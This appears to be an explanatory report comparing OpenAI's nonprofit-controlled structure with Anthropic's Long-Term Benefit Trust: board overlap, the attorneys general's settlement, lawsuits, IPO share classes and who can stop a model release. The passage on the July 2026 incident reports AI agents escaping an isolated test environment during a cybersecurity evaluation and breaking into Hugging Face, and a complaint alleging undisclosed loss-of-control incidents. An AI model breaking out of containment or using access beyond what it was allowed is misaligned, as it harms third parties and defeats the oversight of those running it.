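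A more practical objection is that the two boards overlap. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The Foundation's power to dismiss PBC directors means little if its own directors would have to dismiss themselves. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors could keep the two roles apart. The attorneys general responded with annual training on directors' duties and a requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation.

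OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", according to Fried and Reiter. It argues that the structure lets the mission and commercial success "advance together", and that the Foundation can remove PBC directors at any time and for any reason. One advantage of the overlap is that directors who sit on both boards learn about the business first-hand. But the mission and commercial success do not always advance together, which is why the attorneys general needed a rule for when they conflict.

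### The first year under the new structure

The OpenAI Foundation met the requirement for a second separate director on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, when it announced the appointment of Paul Christiano. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website published in October 2026, acknowledges that Christiano's appointment satisfied the agreement but calls it the bare minimum. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards, including two bankers who joined in July. The site appears to come from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups. It describes a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its own, and Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that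 the coalition sent him a letter that month asking him to revisit the settlement.

The site also questions how independent the directors are. It says Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally owned shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, and that Sierra, the company Bret Taylor runs, is an OpenAI partner. The settlement requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but lets the board itself judge who qualifies.

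The hardest test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from an isolated testing environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents were involved over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint California later filed. The committee's power to halt releases was of little use because the harm happened during testing. But the committee also oversees safety practices in model development, which should include how OpenAI tests its models. Little is publicly known about what the committee did before or after the break-in.

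The *OpenAI Report Card* treats the incident as evidence that the committee lacked resources, and incorrectly says the memorandum required the Foundation to staff the committee properly. The memorandum instead obliges the PBC to provide, free of charge, the staff and technology the Foundation reasonably needs, and leaves the Foundation to ask for them. Not For Private Gain had recommended full-time staff for the committee in November 2025, arguing that part-time directors could not supervise a company of thousands by themselves.

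Two court cases have also involved the nonprofit's mission, but neither has tested the settlement. On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland rejected Musk's claim that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity he helped to fund. If he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay the Foundation up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026). He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

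The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, finding that he knew about the conduct he complained of before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed the case (Swift and Miller (2026), *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). Musk had argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when, he said, Microsoft's new investment led OpenAI to remove its profit caps (Daily Journal). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims as untimely, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune (2026)). The verdict therefore does not show that OpenAI kept to its charitable purpose or that the 2025 restructuring was lawful.

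California sued on 16 November 2026, naming both the Foundation and the PBC as defendants. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had disclosed only 27. If so, it matters a great deal whether the committee knew about the undisclosed incidents.

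OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

As Xinhua describes the case, Bonta is suing under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and does not rely on the 2025 conditions. Those laws apply to companies whether or not a charity controls them, so he probably does not have to prove that the Foundation's directors neglected their mission, which would be difficult. He wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The memorandum leaves him free to bring other cases, so he could still enforce the conditions separately.

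OpenAI may want to change those conditions before it sells shares to the public. Fried told Gioino in June 2026 that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure held down the share price. Under the memorandum, neither side can end the California agreement without the other's written consent, so OpenAI would have to ask the California attorney general's office, which is now suing it.

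## Is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a better design?

Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a PBC and has never been a charity. Its main safeguard against pressure from investors is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. The Trust improves on OpenAI's arrangements because its trustees do not sit on the board they supervise and have a contractual right to information. But other people can change or end the Trust without the trustees' consent. Before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, a large majority of stockholders could do so. Now the founders and employees, acting together, apparently can.

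### How the trustees came to elect a majority

Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the terms of a funding round in 2021. It set up the Trust in mid-2023, a few months before OpenAI's board fired Altman. When the crisis came, Anthropic said the same thing could not happen there. That claim was well founded at the time because the trustees could elect only one of Anthropic's five directors.

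Anthropic explained in 2023 that ordinary company law gives directors strong reasons to put stockholders' money first, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. PBC status lets directors weigh the public's interests, but it doesn't make them accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore made the Trust a new kind of stockholder, with special Class T shares that carry votes for directors but have almost no financial value. Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary business and concentrate on extreme events. They could, for example, make sure that managers had reason to check new models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to release them before competitors do.

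The Trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and serving trustees now choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), terms last one year and trustees can serve any number of them. Trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic, so they would lose no money if one of their decisions halved its share price. OpenAI's directors were largely in the same position in 2023, which left them free to fire Sam Altman but didn't help them keep him out.

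Fried and Reiter set out how the Trust gained seats in stages. It could elect a second director in May 2026 or once Anthropic had raised $5 billion, whichever came first, and a third in May 2027 or at $6 billion. Anthropic raised far more than that ahead of schedule, so investors' own funding hastened the loss of their board majority. The board later grew to seven directors, and since February 2026 the Trust has had the right to elect four.

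The trustees' right to information comes from a separate agreement with the company, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the Trust. Trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, but the company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information. Such a right could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, when they doubted what Altman told them about safety reviews, although trustees still have to know what to ask for.

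The Trust is weaker than the OpenAI Foundation in other respects. Its purpose copies the company's, so trustees must balance the mission against the interests of stockholders and others affected. Fried and Reiter point out that the trustees and their directors never have to disregard investors and could always put them first. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security.

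The Trust also differs from OpenAI's nonprofit in who can enforce the rules. The company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The Trust is not a charity, so Anthropic has no equivalent of the attorneys general who intervened in OpenAI's restructuring.

### Four votes out of seven

For a time, the Trust's majority was not always enough to carry a vote. Under the charter in force in early 2026, some decisions could require the support of either a director chosen by certain investors or at least 61% of the serving directors. The Trust's four directors made up only 57% of a full board, so for these decisions they needed one more vote, from either the investors' director or one of the two directors elected by common stockholders. A Trust majority of three on the original five-seat board would also have fallen short, at 60%.

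The rule covered decisions listed in an unpublished agreement with investors, so Fried and Reiter could not tell how much power the Trust had lost. At worst, its directors could have blocked major decisions but not made any by themselves. That might have let them stop the release of a dangerous model, but if the list included dismissing the chief executive, they could not have done what OpenAI's board did.

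*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the 61% rule had disappeared from the charter by October 2026. By then the company was preparing to go public, and the Trust did not have the board majority it was entitled to. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, had resigned in May, and the Trust had not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break ties.

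Accounts differ on who held the Trust's other seats. In April, Fried and Reiter counted Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, among the Trust's directors. Instead, loops lists Chris Liddell, inferring his place by elimination. If Fried and Reiter are right, Amodei was both a leader of the company and one of the directors chosen to check its leaders.

### The kill switch

Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement, a provision Fried and Reiter call a kill switch. Anthropic called it a "failsafe" and said the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power, but did not give the figure.

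Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. He later obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware and found that it set voting thresholds for changing the provisions on the Trust. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he wrote that finding nothing worse was a small positive sign, but that his concerns still stood in some form.

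The charter alone could not settle whether stockholders could override the Trust. A post by loops found no provision in the September 2026 version that let them do so. Converting the Trust's special share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shares. The post concludes that the override power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

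Fried and Reiter think the kill switch makes the arrangement workable because directors who know that stockholders can remove them will avoid extreme acts. Stockholders should therefore rarely need to use the switch. Fried and Reiter also doubt that a large majority would end the Trust when humanity was really in danger, since even stockholders who wanted to might fear public criticism or government intervention. They expect that stockholders would most likely act when the Trust's directors were behaving unreasonably and few outsiders would object.

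This argument depends on investors being able to tell the two situations apart. Before a dangerous model has harmed anyone, a justified decision to withhold it may look like an unreasonable one. Investors would also be judging a decision that was costing them money. Fried and Reiter accept that the kill switch makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

Morley and colleagues justified the failsafe in October 2023, before the crisis and these criticisms. They wrote that the Trust was new, so its designers wanted a way to correct mistakes, and that the failsafe protected stockholders against the trustees. The stockholder majority needed to use it would grow as Anthropic gained experience and its technology became more powerful. The Trust's newness is a good reason to make it reversible, but that answers Stein-Perlman only if the final threshold is too high for investors to reach merely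 because the trustees had cost them money.

The founders might have given the Trust some protection. In February 2026 the seven founders each owned slightly less than 2% of the company, or about 13% in total. If votes followed ownership and the threshold was above 87%, they could have blocked a vote against the Trust by themselves. Fried and Reiter expected the listing to dilute the founders' holdings and weaken this protection. Instead, Anthropic gave the founders a special share that new stock cannot dilute.

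### What changed when Anthropic went public

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its registration statement, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public in the United States. It priced the shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading was due to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

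Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
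| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |

The founders' single Class F share outvotes all the Class A shares combined. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned buyers they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share's votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the public's Class A shares. The Class F share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

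The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which fills three of the seven board seats, so they control those three. The Trust fills the other four, although one of them needs additional approval (Zinner). The founders cannot vote out the Trust's directors, since only the Trust elects them. Outside investors no longer have a seat, even though Anthropic created one in 2023 to represent them "into the future".

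The founders and employees together may also be able to overrule the Trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reads the filing this way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). His reading would explain why Anthropic created Class E, which gives employees votes on a few matters but no money. Public investors have no comparable power through the general vote, where they cannot reach even a simple majority.

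Fried and Reiter defended the kill switch as a way for investors to restrain unreasonable trustees. If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can now use it to overrule the Trust include the managers the Trust is supposed to supervise. If the Trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei because they no longer trusted him, Anthropic's founders and staff could respond with a formal vote against the Trust, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to bring Altman back.

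The new structure still protects the mission better against outside investors, who might otherwise have ended the Trust to raise profits. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the Class F share lets them keep control after they do. They may well care more about safety than a pension fund would. But the Trust offers less protection against the founders themselves, and OpenAI's directors believed in 2023 that their problem was the chief executive.

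Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to take over after that. The Trust's share has no expiry date. But he thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and its membership supports him. In October 2026, Lichtenberg listed four trustees:

- Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust
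- Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

The fifth seat was empty. Of the first five trustees, only Shah remained, and the Trust had lost Paul Christiano's expertise in AI safety.

### Vetoes and decisions about models

The Trust has much less direct power than the OpenAI Foundation, which can veto a merger and whose Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. Fried and Reiter's paper is inconsistent about whether the Trust can veto changes to Anthropic's public benefit. A table in the paper says it can, but the text gives the Trust only five days' notice of certain major transactions, and a change to the public benefit is not one of them. The registration statement fits the text better, since the Trust's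 Class T stock has no vote on matters put to stockholders generally. The early 2026 charter did let the Trust protect its right to appoint directors, because it generally required the Trust's consent to changes in the size of the board.

The trustees can still block some changes through their directors. Delaware law requires the board to approve a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it, so four directors could stop a change to the company's mission. The advance notice also gives trustees time to talk to their directors. According to loops, the September 2026 charter required this notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

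It is less clear who has final authority over releasing a dangerous model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law said he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the filing does identify who can pause a release, but urges investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

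Frazier also discussed the filing with Roberto Tallarita in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), including what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Tallarita had argued earlier, in discussing OpenAI, that a board's legal powers do not bind the staff and suppliers it depends on. That argument also applies to Anthropic.

Anthropic's suppliers have almost no votes as stockholders, but they have other forms of leverage. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both in Class N shares. According to Zinner, suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses rent. Zinner notes that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to press the company. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year from 30 September 2026, and roughly $900 billion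 over a much longer period, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private share sale, so it could probably afford a short pause. A long one would be much harder, because Anthropic would have to keep paying its bills without the revenue from a profitable model it had not released.

### How Anthropic has behaved under the Trust

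The Trust's publicly documented acts are all appointments of directors and trustees, and there is no documented case of it changing a decision about a model. This is weak evidence against the Trust, since trustees might influence managers in private and Anthropic never expected them to intervene often. But it means the case for the Trust still depends on its design.

In February 2026, the month the Trust gained the right to elect four directors, Anthropic loosened one of its main safety commitments. It had promised to pause work on a model it might classify as dangerous. Under the new policy, it would not pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Fried and Reiter, who attribute the change to competition. The trustees may have agreed with the change, or they may have objected without preventing it.

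The listing documents support the same view. Mowshowitz concludes from them that Anthropic will slow the development of advanced AI only if the rest of the industry does too, and that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies selling shares have reasons to reassure investors, so the documents may understate what Anthropic would do.

In a comparison published by the AI Now Institute in November 2026, Lévesque found that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all favour financial interests. Google has neither a controlling nonprofit nor a trust like Anthropic's. If the finding is right, OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust have not been enough to set those companies apart from Google in this respect, though the comparison cannot show how either company would have behaved without that oversight.
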